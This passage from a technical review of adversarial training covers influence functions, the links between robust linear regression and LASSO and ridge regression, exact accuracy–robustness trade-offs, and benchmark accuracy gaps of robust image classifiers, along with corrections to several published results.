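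$$\frac{1}{1+t}\left(1+B\,\frac{t}{1+t}\right)$$

The published version has 2B instead of B because the calculation counts the added error twice. Deng and colleagues correctly conclude that heavy noise reduces the cost, but light noise increases it whenever B is greater than 1. In the worked example, B = 4 and the cost stays above its original level until t reaches 3. By then the loss on the noisy inputs has risen from 1 to 4, which is a large increase to accept for a less sensitive model.

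The paper comes closest to a neural network with kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities between an input and all the training points. Changing one training input can affect the predictions for all the others, so the formula needs extra terms. Deng and colleagues tested it on MNIST with the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of a very wide two-layer network, and averaged the results over ten random draws of 300 images. The discrepancy between the formula and actual robust training again shrank as ε did, although it was larger than in the regression with two inputs. Such a wide network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters, so the test is weak evidence about deep networks in ordinary use.

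### An attacker with a shared budget

The usual attacker has the same budget for every input. In Wasserstein robust optimisation, the attacker has one budget for the whole dataset and can move some inputs further than others. The budget limits an average of the individual changes:

$$\big(\mathbb E\|\delta\|^u\big)^{1/u}\le\varepsilon$$

With u = 2, for example, it limits the root mean square change. As u grows, large changes to individual inputs count more heavily, and as u tends to infinity, every input again has the same budget.

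Bartl and colleagues derived the movement of the best parameters for any finite u greater than 1. With g and φ again the input gradient and the worst direction, and v defined by 1/u + 1/v = 1, it is

$$-\big(\mathbb E\|g\|^v\big)^{\frac1v-1}\,H^{-1}\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\ell\;\phi\;\|g\|^{v-1}\big]$$

This formula adds the weight ‖g‖^(v−1) to the earlier one, because the attacker chooses to perturb inputs more where the loss is steeper. As u goes to infinity, v goes to 1, the weights become 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier −H⁻¹Φ, although the theorem doesn't cover that limit. In the worked example with u = 2, the influence is −1 instead of −0.798, because the attacker can concentrate on the points with the largest errors.

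Bartl and colleagues also connect this result to the classical influence function. For u = 2, the parameters move in proportion to the average rate at which each point's classical influence changes as the point moves along its input gradient. They checked the formula on a regularised regression with ten inputs and 2,000 observations, and the predicted changes in the coefficients closely matched the exact ones.

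Deng and colleagues give a formula for distributional attacks that is correct only for u = 1. They assume that the attacker uses the whole budget on the one training point with the steepest loss. Suppose u = 2 and 100 training points all have a gradient of length 1. Using the whole budget on one point moves it by 10ε and raises the average loss by 0.1ε, whereas using the same budget to move every point by ε raises the average loss by ε. The paper's remark that more training data reduces the influence when u is greater than 1 comes from this mistake.

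For neural networks, Bartl and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the budget. This rate is (E‖g‖^v)^(1/v). The measure needs no attack algorithm and works for any architecture, but very confident networks with gradient masking can look robust on it and still misclassify every image under attack.

Second-order terms might extend the range of such formulas. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives one for the worst-case loss and uses it to find a better starting point for neural networks that solve robust optimisation problems. The result describes the change in the loss, not in the best parameters, so it doesn't directly correct the adversarial influence function. It also assumes that the input gradient stays away from zero,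 and its curvature condition holds for losses that are concave in the input, whereas squared error is convex.

### Networks that fit their training data

The theorem behind −H⁻¹Φ assumes that the clean loss has a single best parameter setting inside the allowed region, that the Hessian there is invertible, and that the input gradient is not zero at any training point. Large networks that fit their data perfectly break all of these assumptions, or come so close to breaking them that the formula has no practical value.

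**A single best setting.** A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well. Adversarial training, even with a tiny budget, favors those with small input gradients. If ordinary training found a different one, the parameters have to jump a finite distance however small ε is, which a derivative can't describe. The tie-breaking rule for the ends of the trade-off curve avoids this in theory, but ordinary training doesn't apply it. With cross-entropy there may be no best setting at all, because a network that classifies every training image correctly can often keep lowering the loss by making its scores larger without end.

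**An invertible Hessian.** Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the network's predictions, so the loss is flat along that direction and the Hessian has no inverse. The small example network in Deng and colleagues' 2019 paper can have the same problem, although they assume an invertible Hessian. That network squares the output of each hidden unit and has a penalty on large weights. If two hidden units have equal output weights, rotating their input weights into each other changes neither the predictions nor the penalty.

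The derivation assumes **non-zero input gradients**. With squared error, the input gradient is proportional to the prediction error, so it is zero at any training point the network fits exactly. There is then no worst direction to first order, and the loss under attack grows like ε². In linear regression without noise, for instance, the best weights may not move until the attack reaches a certain size. The 2019 paper leaves zero gradients to future work. The theorem of Bartl and colleagues allows them only where the mixed derivative ∇_x∇_θℓ is also zero, which it generally is not at a perfectly fitted point.

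With cross-entropy the gradients are never exactly zero, so the last assumption formally holds, but the first-order formula can still be very inaccurate. Suppose a two-class classifier has the loss log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is large when the classifier is confidently right. At z = 10, the loss and the size of its slope are both about 0.000045. By the first-order formula, an attack that reduces z to 0 raises the loss by about 0.00045. The true rise is 0.69, about 1,500 times as much. An ordinary network on CIFAR-10 loses all its accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255, so that budget is far from small for such a network.

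The usual remedy for a Hessian that isn't invertible is damping, which replaces H with H + μI for a small positive μ. This amounts to replacing the loss near the trained parameters with a bowl-shaped approximation and adding a penalty for moving away. Deng and colleagues recommend damping in both papers, including for networks whose training stopped before reaching a minimum. It makes little difference in steep directions. If Φ has a component of 1 along a direction with curvature 10, setting μ = 0.01 changes the predicted movement from 0.1 to 0.0999. But if the curvature is 0.001, the predicted movement is 91 with μ = 0.01 and 167 with μ = 0.005, so the choice of μ largely determines the answer for nearly flat directions. Damping also does nothing about input gradients that are close to zero.

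Computation is a smaller obstacle. A network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, too many to store, but standard methods can find H⁻¹Φ without the whole matrix. They repeatedly multiply H by a vector, and each product takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations.

### Tracking a set of solutions

Wang and colleagues address the problem of multiple solutions with set-valued sensitivity analysis, which studies how the whole set of best parameter settings changes when the training inputs change. Their result covers fully connected ReLU networks that fit their training data, under a condition on the rank of the derivatives. They prove that each layer's new solutions near the original one stay within a distance of the old set that is proportional to the size of the input change.

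To estimate the new solutions, they look for every movement v of the parameters that satisfies the linear equation

$$H v+\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L\;\Delta x=0$$

where L is the average loss and Δx is the change in the training inputs. If H is invertible there is exactly one such v, and it is the ordinary influence function. If not, there is a whole family of them, and a least-squares calculation finds a member without inverting anything.

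Their toy example is a network with two weights that predicts w₁w₂x. The training points are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 2 fits perfectly. Reducing both inputs by 20%, to 0.8 and 1.6, changes the condition for a perfect fit to w₁w₂ = 2.5. Starting from (1, 2), the linear equation requires a movement (v₁, v₂) with 2v₁ + v₂ = 0.4. The shortest such movement leads to (1.16, 2.08), whose product is 2.41. This isn't quite a perfect fit, but the loss on the changed data falls from 0.4 to about 0.01. An ordinary influence function would fail here because the Hessian at (1, 2) has no inverse.

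Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a deep network, a ResNet-56 pretrained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 of the dataset's images. They changed ten images slightly, which raised the network's loss on those images to 0.0045. Adjusting the weights as the method prescribed lowered the loss to 0.00006. They then retrained the network on the changed data to measure how far the weights actually moved. The relative change was 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, while the method had predicted 19 × 10⁻⁵, about 3.5 times as much. Some disagreement is expected when many solutions fit equally well, since retraining may reach a different one. Still, the gap shows that a good estimate of the loss doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how far the weights move.

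The method also became less accurate as the changes grew. The step sizes below are relative to the norm of the data.

| Step size | Loss with the original weights | Loss with the estimated weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 0.0045 | 0.00006 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 1.19 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 3.35 | 1.9 |

At the smallest step the estimated weights remove nearly all of the added loss, but at the largest they remove less than half.

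This experiment is only an indirect test of the adversarial influence function. The researchers chose the changes to a few images in advance and kept them fixed, whereas adversarial training changes every image and keeps adjusting the attack as the parameters move. The set-valued method also takes the direction of each change as an input, so it works with a singular Hessian but not with an undefined worst direction. Its errors on a deep network at such small steps are another reason not to use the influence function to rank architectures at a budget of 8/255.

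## What does adversarial training do to a linear model?

We can calculate the effect of adversarial training on linear regression at any attack budget, even when the model fits its data perfectly and the adversarial influence function fails. The calculation shows that adversarial training penalises large weights, much as two standard statistical methods do.

### The worst attack

A linear model predicts xᵀθ, a weighted sum of the inputs, and its residual on a data point is r = y − xᵀθ. An attack δ changes the prediction by δᵀθ. By Hölder's inequality, an attacker with budget ε in the ℓp norm can change the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and can reach this maximum in either direction. The attacker moves the prediction further away from y, so the worst squared loss is

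$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(y-(x+\delta)^\top\theta\big)^2=\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The q-norm is the dual of the attack norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights, while ℓ2 is its own dual. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0), the residual is 1 and ε is 0.1. An ℓ∞ attacker can change the prediction by 0.3, which raises the squared loss from 1 to 1.69. An ℓ2 attacker can change it by 0.22, which raises the loss to 1.50.

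Averaging over the training points, with a bar for the average, gives

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta)=\overline{r^2}+2\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\overline{|r|}+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

The first term is the clean loss, and the other two grow with the size of the weights. The expression is convex in θ and no longer contains an inner maximum, so standard software can minimise it without attack steps. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to compare adversarial training with older ways of keeping weights small.

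### LASSO and ridge regression

Ordinary regression minimises the mean squared residual. When there are many inputs and few data points, it tends to fit the noise by using large weights. The LASSO and ridge regression discourage this by adding a penalty:

$$\text{LASSO: }\ \overline{r^2}+\lambda\|\theta\|_1\qquad\qquad \text{ridge: }\ \overline{r^2}+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and ordinary regression gives two weights of 2 and 0.3. With λ = 1, the LASSO subtracts 0.5 from each weight and stops at zero, leaving 1.5 and 0. Ridge regression halves both, leaving 1 and 0.15. The LASSO therefore drops weak inputs, while ridge regression keeps every input but shrinks its weight.

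Training against an ℓ∞ attack penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights, as the LASSO does, and training against an ℓ2 attack penalises their ℓ2 norm, as ridge regression does. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on ten variables from 442 diabetes patients. As they varied ε and λ, training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost the same sequence of weights as the LASSO. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave results similar to those of ridge regression, except that a large enough ε set every weight to exactly zero, which ridge regression never does at a finite λ.

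### What "equivalent" means

Deng and colleagues (2019) state that adversarial training under ℓ∞ attacks is equivalent to the LASSO when there are more weights than data points and no noise. They mean that for every budget ε, there is some λ for which the LASSO gives the same weights. The two objectives are still different functions, and λ depends on the data as well as on ε.

Even in this limited sense, the equivalence is not generally true. The LASSO objective depends on the weights only through their ℓ1 norm and the mean squared residual. The adversarial loss also contains the mean absolute residual, which can differ between two models with the same mean squared residual. The proof wrongly assumes, without argument, that a model with a smaller norm and the same mean squared residual must also have a lower adversarial loss.

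A small counterexample has two data points and three weights. The input (1, 0, 0) has output 1 and the input (0, 2, 0) has output 2, so the true weights (1, 1, 0) fit both. The results under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.6 are as follows.

| Weights | Residuals | Mean squared residual | ℓ1 norm | Adversarial loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.54, 1, 0), from adversarial training | 0.46 and 0 | 0.107 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
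| (0.59, 0.90, 0), from the LASSO | 0.41 and 0.21 | 0.107 | 1.48 | 1.45 |

The LASSO reaches the same mean squared residual with a smaller norm, so no λ makes it choose the weights from adversarial training.

The equivalence does hold exactly in some cases. With unlimited, normally distributed data, the mean absolute residual is always √(2/π) times the root mean square residual. The adversarial loss then depends only on the norm and the mean squared residual, so its minimiser is also a LASSO or ridge solution for some λ. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the equivalence is also exact when all outputs are positive, every input averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its output. Every residual is then positive, and their mean equals the mean output, whatever the weights are. They also show that the equivalence holds approximately when the inputs are distributed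 symmetrically around zero.

A third exact case replaces the separate budget for each data point with a shared one. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study attackers whose budget limits an average of the changes. If it limits the root mean square change, the worst-case loss is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\overline{r^2}}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

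For ℓ∞ changes, minimising this is equivalent to the square-root LASSO, whose solutions are also LASSO solutions. As the average gives more weight to large changes, the method approaches ordinary adversarial training.

The main practical difference from the LASSO is that the penalty adjusts to the noise. In adversarial training, the strength corresponding to λ is about 2ε times the mean absolute residual, plus a term in ε². Noisier data have larger residuals, so they get a stronger penalty. In the error bounds of Ribeiro and colleagues, a good λ for the LASSO is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which we usually don't know, but a good ε does not scale with it. On a wheat genetics dataset, they set ε by a rule based on this result, and adversarial training performed about as well as a LASSO tuned by cross-validation. Stefansson and colleagues proved that the same property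 holds for their whole family of shared budgets.

### A threshold before the weights move

Without noise, a small attack may not change the best weights at all. Suppose y = 2x exactly, where x is a standard normal variable. A model with slope θ has the residual (2 − θ)x. For slopes between 0 and 2, the adversarial loss is

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta)=(2-\theta)^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varepsilon\,\theta(2-\theta)+\varepsilon^2\theta^2$$

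Now lower the slope from 2 to 2 − t for a small t. The last term falls by about 4ε²t, because the attacker has a smaller weight to exploit. The middle term rises by about 4√(2/π)εt, because the model now has residuals. (The first term rises only by t², which is negligible.) The change therefore pays only if ε is greater than √(2/π), or about 0.80 standard deviations of x. For larger budgets, the best slope is

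$$\theta=\frac{2\,(1-\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon)}{1-2\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}$$

until it reaches zero at ε = √(π/2), or about 1.25.

| Budget ε | Best slope | Clean loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.54 | 2.14 |
| 1.25 and above | 0 | 4 |

Below the threshold, the most accurate model is also the most robust, so the trade-off curve is a single point. If the same relation is noisy, as in the worked example for the influence function, the best slope falls as soon as any perturbation is allowed, because the residuals are already large and a slight change of slope hardly affects their average size.

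With many independent inputs of variance 1, the threshold stays at 0.80 for ℓ2 attacks, although a typical input vector gets longer as the number of inputs grows. For ℓ∞ attacks with s equally important inputs, it is 0.80/√s, because the attacker can change every input by ε at once. With 100 such inputs, the weights start to shrink at ε = 0.08 and reach zero at 0.125.

Ribeiro and colleagues proved a similar result for any finite dataset with more weights than data points, with or without noise. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly. Adversarial training chooses the one with the smallest dual norm, and does so for every budget up to

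$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},\qquad \hat\alpha=\arg\max_{\|X^\top\alpha\|_p\le1}\alpha^\top y$$

Here n is the number of data points, X has one row per data point and one column per input, and y lists the outputs. They also showed that all the weights are zero once ε reaches ‖Xᵀy‖_p/‖y‖₁. In the two-point counterexample, these limits are 0.5 and 1.33.

The LASSO and ridge regression approach a perfect fit only gradually, as λ goes to zero. In simulations with 60 data points and 200 inputs, adversarial training switched abruptly to a perfect fit at the predicted budget. We can see why with a single data point where y = 1 and x has length 1. The best weights have the form ax, and the square root of the adversarial loss is |1 − a| + ε|a|. Its minimum is at a = 0 if ε is above 1 and jumps to a = 1, a perfect fit, once ε falls below 1.

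A linear model that fits the training data perfectly with small weights resists only attacks that match the norm used to measure those weights. If we choose the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm and then test the model against ℓ∞ attacks, the bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of features. Adding features can then make the model less robust.

### How close the weights stay to the truth

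Deng and colleagues also bound the distance between the adversarially trained weights θ̂ and the true weights θ\*, again for more weights than data points and no noise. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the true weights have no residuals, so their adversarial loss is ε²‖θ\*‖₁². The minimiser cannot do worse:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\hat\theta\|_1\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\|\theta^*\|_1^2$$

It follows that θ̂ has an ℓ1 norm no larger than that of θ\* and a mean squared residual of at most ε²‖θ\*‖₁². Neither conclusion depends on the faulty equivalence with the LASSO.

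Small residuals don't yet guarantee weights close to the truth, because very different weights can fit the same few points. Deng and colleagues therefore assume that only s of the true weights are non-zero, and add a condition called the restricted eigenvalue condition. It requires

$$\tfrac1n\|Xv\|_2^2\ge\tau\|v\|_2^2$$

for some positive τ and every change v to the weights that falls mainly on those s weights. Random designs satisfy it with high probability if there are enough data points compared with s. The difference θ̂ − θ\* is such a change, so

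$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_2\le\frac{\varepsilon\,\|\theta^*\|_1}{\sqrt\tau}$$

The paper's first step also gives the ℓ1 norm of θ\*, but the proof of the corollary replaces this with the ℓ2 norm, which can be smaller by a factor of up to √s.

The printed bound is false. Suppose 100 of the true weights equal 1 and the rest are 0, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and there are fewer data points than weights but enough for τ to be close to 1. At ε = 0.2, training sets every weight to zero, so the distance from the true weights is 10. That exceeds the printed bound, which is about 2, but not the corrected one, which is about 20.

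The paper then extends the result along the trade-off curve. At mixing weight ξ, the true weights have a combined loss of ξε²‖θ\*‖₁², so the same argument gives

$$\|\hat\theta_\xi-\theta^*\|_2\le\frac{\sqrt\xi\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta^*\|_1}{\sqrt\tau}$$

Deng and colleagues' theorem has √ξ in its first part but ξ in the final bound. At ξ = 0.25, this makes the printed bound half the size it should be. The printed bound also fails in simple cases. With one data point, x = (1, 0) and y = 1, and true weights (1, 0), the condition holds with τ = ½. At ε = 4 and ξ = 0.05, the trained weights are (0.57, 0). Their distance from the true weights is 0.43, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.28 but not the corrected bound of 1.26.

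Even the corrected bounds are loose for small attacks. Under the same conditions, the true weights θ\* fit the data perfectly, and every other perfect fit has a larger ℓ1 norm. By the theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues, adversarial training therefore recovers θ\* exactly when ε is below a threshold. The actual distance from θ\* is zero in that range, but the bounds still grow in proportion to ε.

### The exact curve for linear regression

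With noise, there is a real trade-off, and Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated it exactly. They assume independent standard normal inputs, normal noise and ℓ2 attacks. If S is the clean loss of a linear model with weights θ, its adversarial loss is

$$S+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_2\sqrt S+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$$

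Both losses are convex in θ, so sweeping the mixing weight gives the whole frontier. Every model on the frontier has the true weights multiplied by a single factor between 0 and 1. The table shows three of these models, calculated from their formula with ε = 0.5 and with signal and noise variances both equal to 1.

| Factor on the true weights | Clean loss | Adversarial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
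| 1.00 (most accurate) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 (most robust) | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The middle model achieves about two-thirds of the possible gain in robustness with about a sixth of the full increase in clean loss. No algorithm that produces a linear model can achieve a better trade-off than this curve, however much data or computation it uses.

With finite data, the result depends on the number of data points per weight. Javanmard and colleagues let the numbers of data points and weights grow in a fixed ratio and derived the losses from an optimisation problem with only five unknowns. Simulations with 1,000 weights agreed closely with the theory. As the number of data points per weight rises, the curve that adversarial training can reach approaches the frontier and coincides with it in the limit. Varying the training budget then produces every frontier model, which is not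 guaranteed for models in general.

When data are scarce, there may be no trade-off at first. With fewer data points than weights, adversarial training with a small or moderate budget lowers the clean loss, because the estimated weights are very noisy and shrinking them removes some of the noise, as in ridge regression. With ten data points per weight, there is little noise to remove, so the clean loss is almost flat for very small budgets and then climbs. This matches what Tsipras and colleagues observed in neural networks.

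Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) extended the analysis to any attack norm and to correlated inputs in *Robust Linear Regression*. A model that balances its distance from the true weights against ε² times the squared dual norm of its own weights achieves the lowest possible adversarial loss, up to a constant factor. For the example in the table, this rule multiplies the weights by 1/(1 + ε²) = 0.80. They call the result a "free lunch" because accepting this model's clean loss is enough to get near-optimal robustness.

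The constant factor weakens this claim. Even the most accurate model in the table has an adversarial loss only 16% above the minimum, so a result that ignores constants might not distinguish between the three models' robustness. The theorem is more informative in high dimensions, where the most accurate model's adversarial loss can be many times the minimum.

### Separating the number of weights from the number of inputs

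A linear model has one weight per input, so adding a weight also gives the attacker another input to change. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) avoided this by studying random-features models in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*. These are two-layer networks in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the second layer. The number of trained weights can then grow while the number of inputs stays the same.

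They derived the exact robust error for a linear relation with noise, under ℓ2 attacks. Without an attack, the error peaks when there are as many weights as data points, then falls again, and is lowest for extremely large models. Under attack, the peak moves to larger models, and very large models are often worse than medium-sized ones. For instance, with three data points per input, no noise and an attack budget of 0.5 or less, the best model has more weights than data points, but the robust error rises in models larger than that.

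At budgets of 1 or more in the same setting, adversarial training did worse than a model that always predicts zero, whatever the number of weights. The zero model was available during training, so the chosen weights must have had a lower adversarial loss on the training points but failed to generalise to new ones under attack. The result may not apply to networks that also train their first layer, because these can learn features that are less sensitive to attacks.

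### Two normally distributed classes

Classification allows a stronger kind of result, covering all models and not only linear ones. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, consider two classes with means μ and −μ and independent normal variation of variance 1 in every input. A share π of the data belongs to the positive class. For an ℓ2 budget smaller than the length of μ, they proved that the most robust classifier answers "positive" when

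$$x^\top\mu\,\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\Big)>\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The attack acts as if it moved the two means closer together. If the classes are equally common, the right-hand side is zero and ε has no effect on the decision, so one classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust. If one class is rarer, the boundary moves towards it. (The earlier example of sound and faulty parts is a one-dimensional case of this formula.)

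With μ of length 1, a positive share of 20% and ε = 0.5, the two best classifiers perform as follows.

| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error | Share of the rare class recognised without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate | 11.2% | 20.8% | 62% |
| Most robust | 13.7% | 18.6% | 35% |

The overall clean error rises by only 2.5 points, but the robust classifier misses most of the rare class. Dobriban and colleagues proved that for any classifier, some linear classifier does at least as well on both clean and robust error. Therefore, neither a deep network nor more training data can remove this trade-off.

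When three classes lie in a row, with 30% of the data in the middle class and 35% in each outer class, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle class. A tiny change in the perturbation budget can be enough to make the classifier stop predicting that class.

Balanced classes remove the trade-off only in special cases. For ℓ∞ attacks, the best robust linear classifier shrinks every component of μ toward zero by ε and sets those smaller than ε in magnitude to zero, much as the LASSO does. Its relative weights on the inputs therefore differ from those of the most accurate classifier, unless all the components of μ have the same magnitude.

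Unequal variances have a similar effect under ℓ2 attacks. If Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, the best robust weights for balanced classes are

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is now a number that starts at zero and grows with the budget. This has the same form as ridge regression. Suppose one input has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has means of only ±0.2 but a standard deviation of 0.1. The most accurate classifier gives the second input 20 times the weight of the first, and its clean error is 1.3%. An ℓ2 attack of 0.2 can cancel the second input's signal completely, which raises the error to 32.8%. The most robust classifier gives the second input only about twice the weight of the first. Its robust error is 17.5%, but its clean error is 8.2%.

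### A transformer that learns linear classifiers

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves that a linear transformer with many layers can learn to produce these robust weights for new tasks. A linear transformer leaves out the softmax function that ordinary transformers use to weight their inputs. Each task has two balanced, normally distributed classes, rotated in a random direction. The network receives N labelled, unaltered examples from a task and then classifies an attacked input without changing its parameters.

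With enough layers, and after adversarial training on T tasks, its robust error on a new task exceeds the lowest possible value by at most about

$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

up to a constant. The number of layers needed is at most the number of different variances among the directions that help to separate the classes. If there is only one such variance, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, and ordinary training is enough. If there are two or more, ordinary training leaves a fixed gap in robust error even with unlimited tasks and examples. Under mild conditions, Kumano also proved that adversarial training has a cost in clean accuracy that unlimited data cannot remove.

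Kumano then trained ordinary six-layer transformers with softmax to tell pairs of image classes apart and tested them on classes they had not seen in training. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
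| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Robust accuracy rose by far more than the variation between runs. Clean accuracy clearly fell on Tiny ImageNet, but on Caltech-256 the fall was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. We can infer little about image classifiers in general from the theorem, because the linear transformer's output is a linear function of the attacked input for a given set of examples.

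### From linear models to deep networks

Some of these results depend on the squared loss and already change for a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. There the attack reduces the margin, which is the score in favour of the correct class. Ribeiro and colleagues show that for a label y = ±1 the worst-case loss is

$$\ell\big(y\,x^\top\theta-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)$$

If some weights classify every training point correctly under attack, doubling them doubles every margin left after the attack, which lowers the loss. In that case, adversarial training changes the relative sizes of the weights but does not keep them small, and the threshold for regression has no direct counterpart in classification.

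In a deep network, the gradient of the output with respect to the input replaces θ in the dual-norm formula. This gradient varies between inputs, and the formula is exact only if the network is linear over the whole range the attacker can reach. Linearity is a reasonable assumption for very small attacks but probably not for attacks of size 8/255. Adversarial training therefore limits how sharply the network's output changes near the training images, which does not require small weights.

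The idea that adversarial training acts as a penalty on sensitivity probably carries over to deep networks. It explains why adversarial training can help when data are scarce, and why it reduces accuracy when the most informative inputs are also the easiest to corrupt. But the exact thresholds, the single shrinking factor and the guarantee that a sweep finds the whole frontier all rely on properties that deep networks lack, so the size of the trade-off in these networks has to be measured.

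## How much accuracy do robust models give up, and what has narrowed the gap?

Robustness papers usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but rarely give the clean accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. VanillaBench (Bunzel, July 2026) provides this figure for 186 robust models on RobustBench. On average, the robust models are 4 to 14 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same architecture, and 8 to 29 points less accurate than the best ordinary models. The best recent robust networks lose much less accuracy, mainly because they were trained on millions of generated images.

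### The gap across 186 models

Each gap is the clean accuracy of a robust model minus that of an ordinary one. Of the several ordinary references Bunzel used, the two most useful here are the best result on Papers with Code, a site that collects published benchmark scores, and an ordinary network with the same architecture, with accuracy taken from the original paper or a public library of models. Bunzel found direct matches for 90 of the 186 models, substituted a related architecture for 94, and had no match for the remaining two.

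| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same architecture (direct matches) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
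| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 (30 models) |

For a company that can use any classifier, the relevant gap is the one to the best ordinary model. Much of that gap exists because the leading ordinary models have different architectures and some were trained on very large outside image collections, not because of adversarial training. The gap to an ordinary model with the same architecture is closer to the cost of robustness Δ, although it is measured in accuracy instead of loss. This same-architecture gap is largest on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10.

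The borrowed baselines matter most when the gap is small. For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, VanillaBench gives an accuracy of 96.00% and RobustBench gives 94.78%. The robust WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% clean accuracy is 3.6 points behind the first figure and 2.3 behind the second. On ImageNet, Bunzel used library models trained with the original recipes even where the library had more accurate ones trained with improved recipes, so the reported gap is probably too small.

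The substitute matches are less reliable, and on CIFAR-100 they contain an error. Bunzel reports that a robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That figure is the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The mean CIFAR-100 gap is 17.5 points with substitutes included. If the error affects all nine models that contain a WideResNet-70-16, using 80.75% as their baseline lowers the mean to about 14.0 points, the same as for the direct matches.

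The averages also combine very different models. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have less than 2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. One of these, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy, has the smallest gap of the direct matches on that test, at 2.18 points. A five-layer network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness is at the other extreme, with 44.73% clean accuracy. Some of the paper's figure captions are also wrong. One says no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the mean is 87.49%.

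In VanillaBench, the mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 86.99% to 91.42%. VanillaBench includes no models newer than 2024.

### The strongest published results

The best models are well ahead of these averages. The table includes results that are too recent for VanillaBench.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
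| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS, a pair of networks | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS, a pair of networks | 81.48% | 58.50% |

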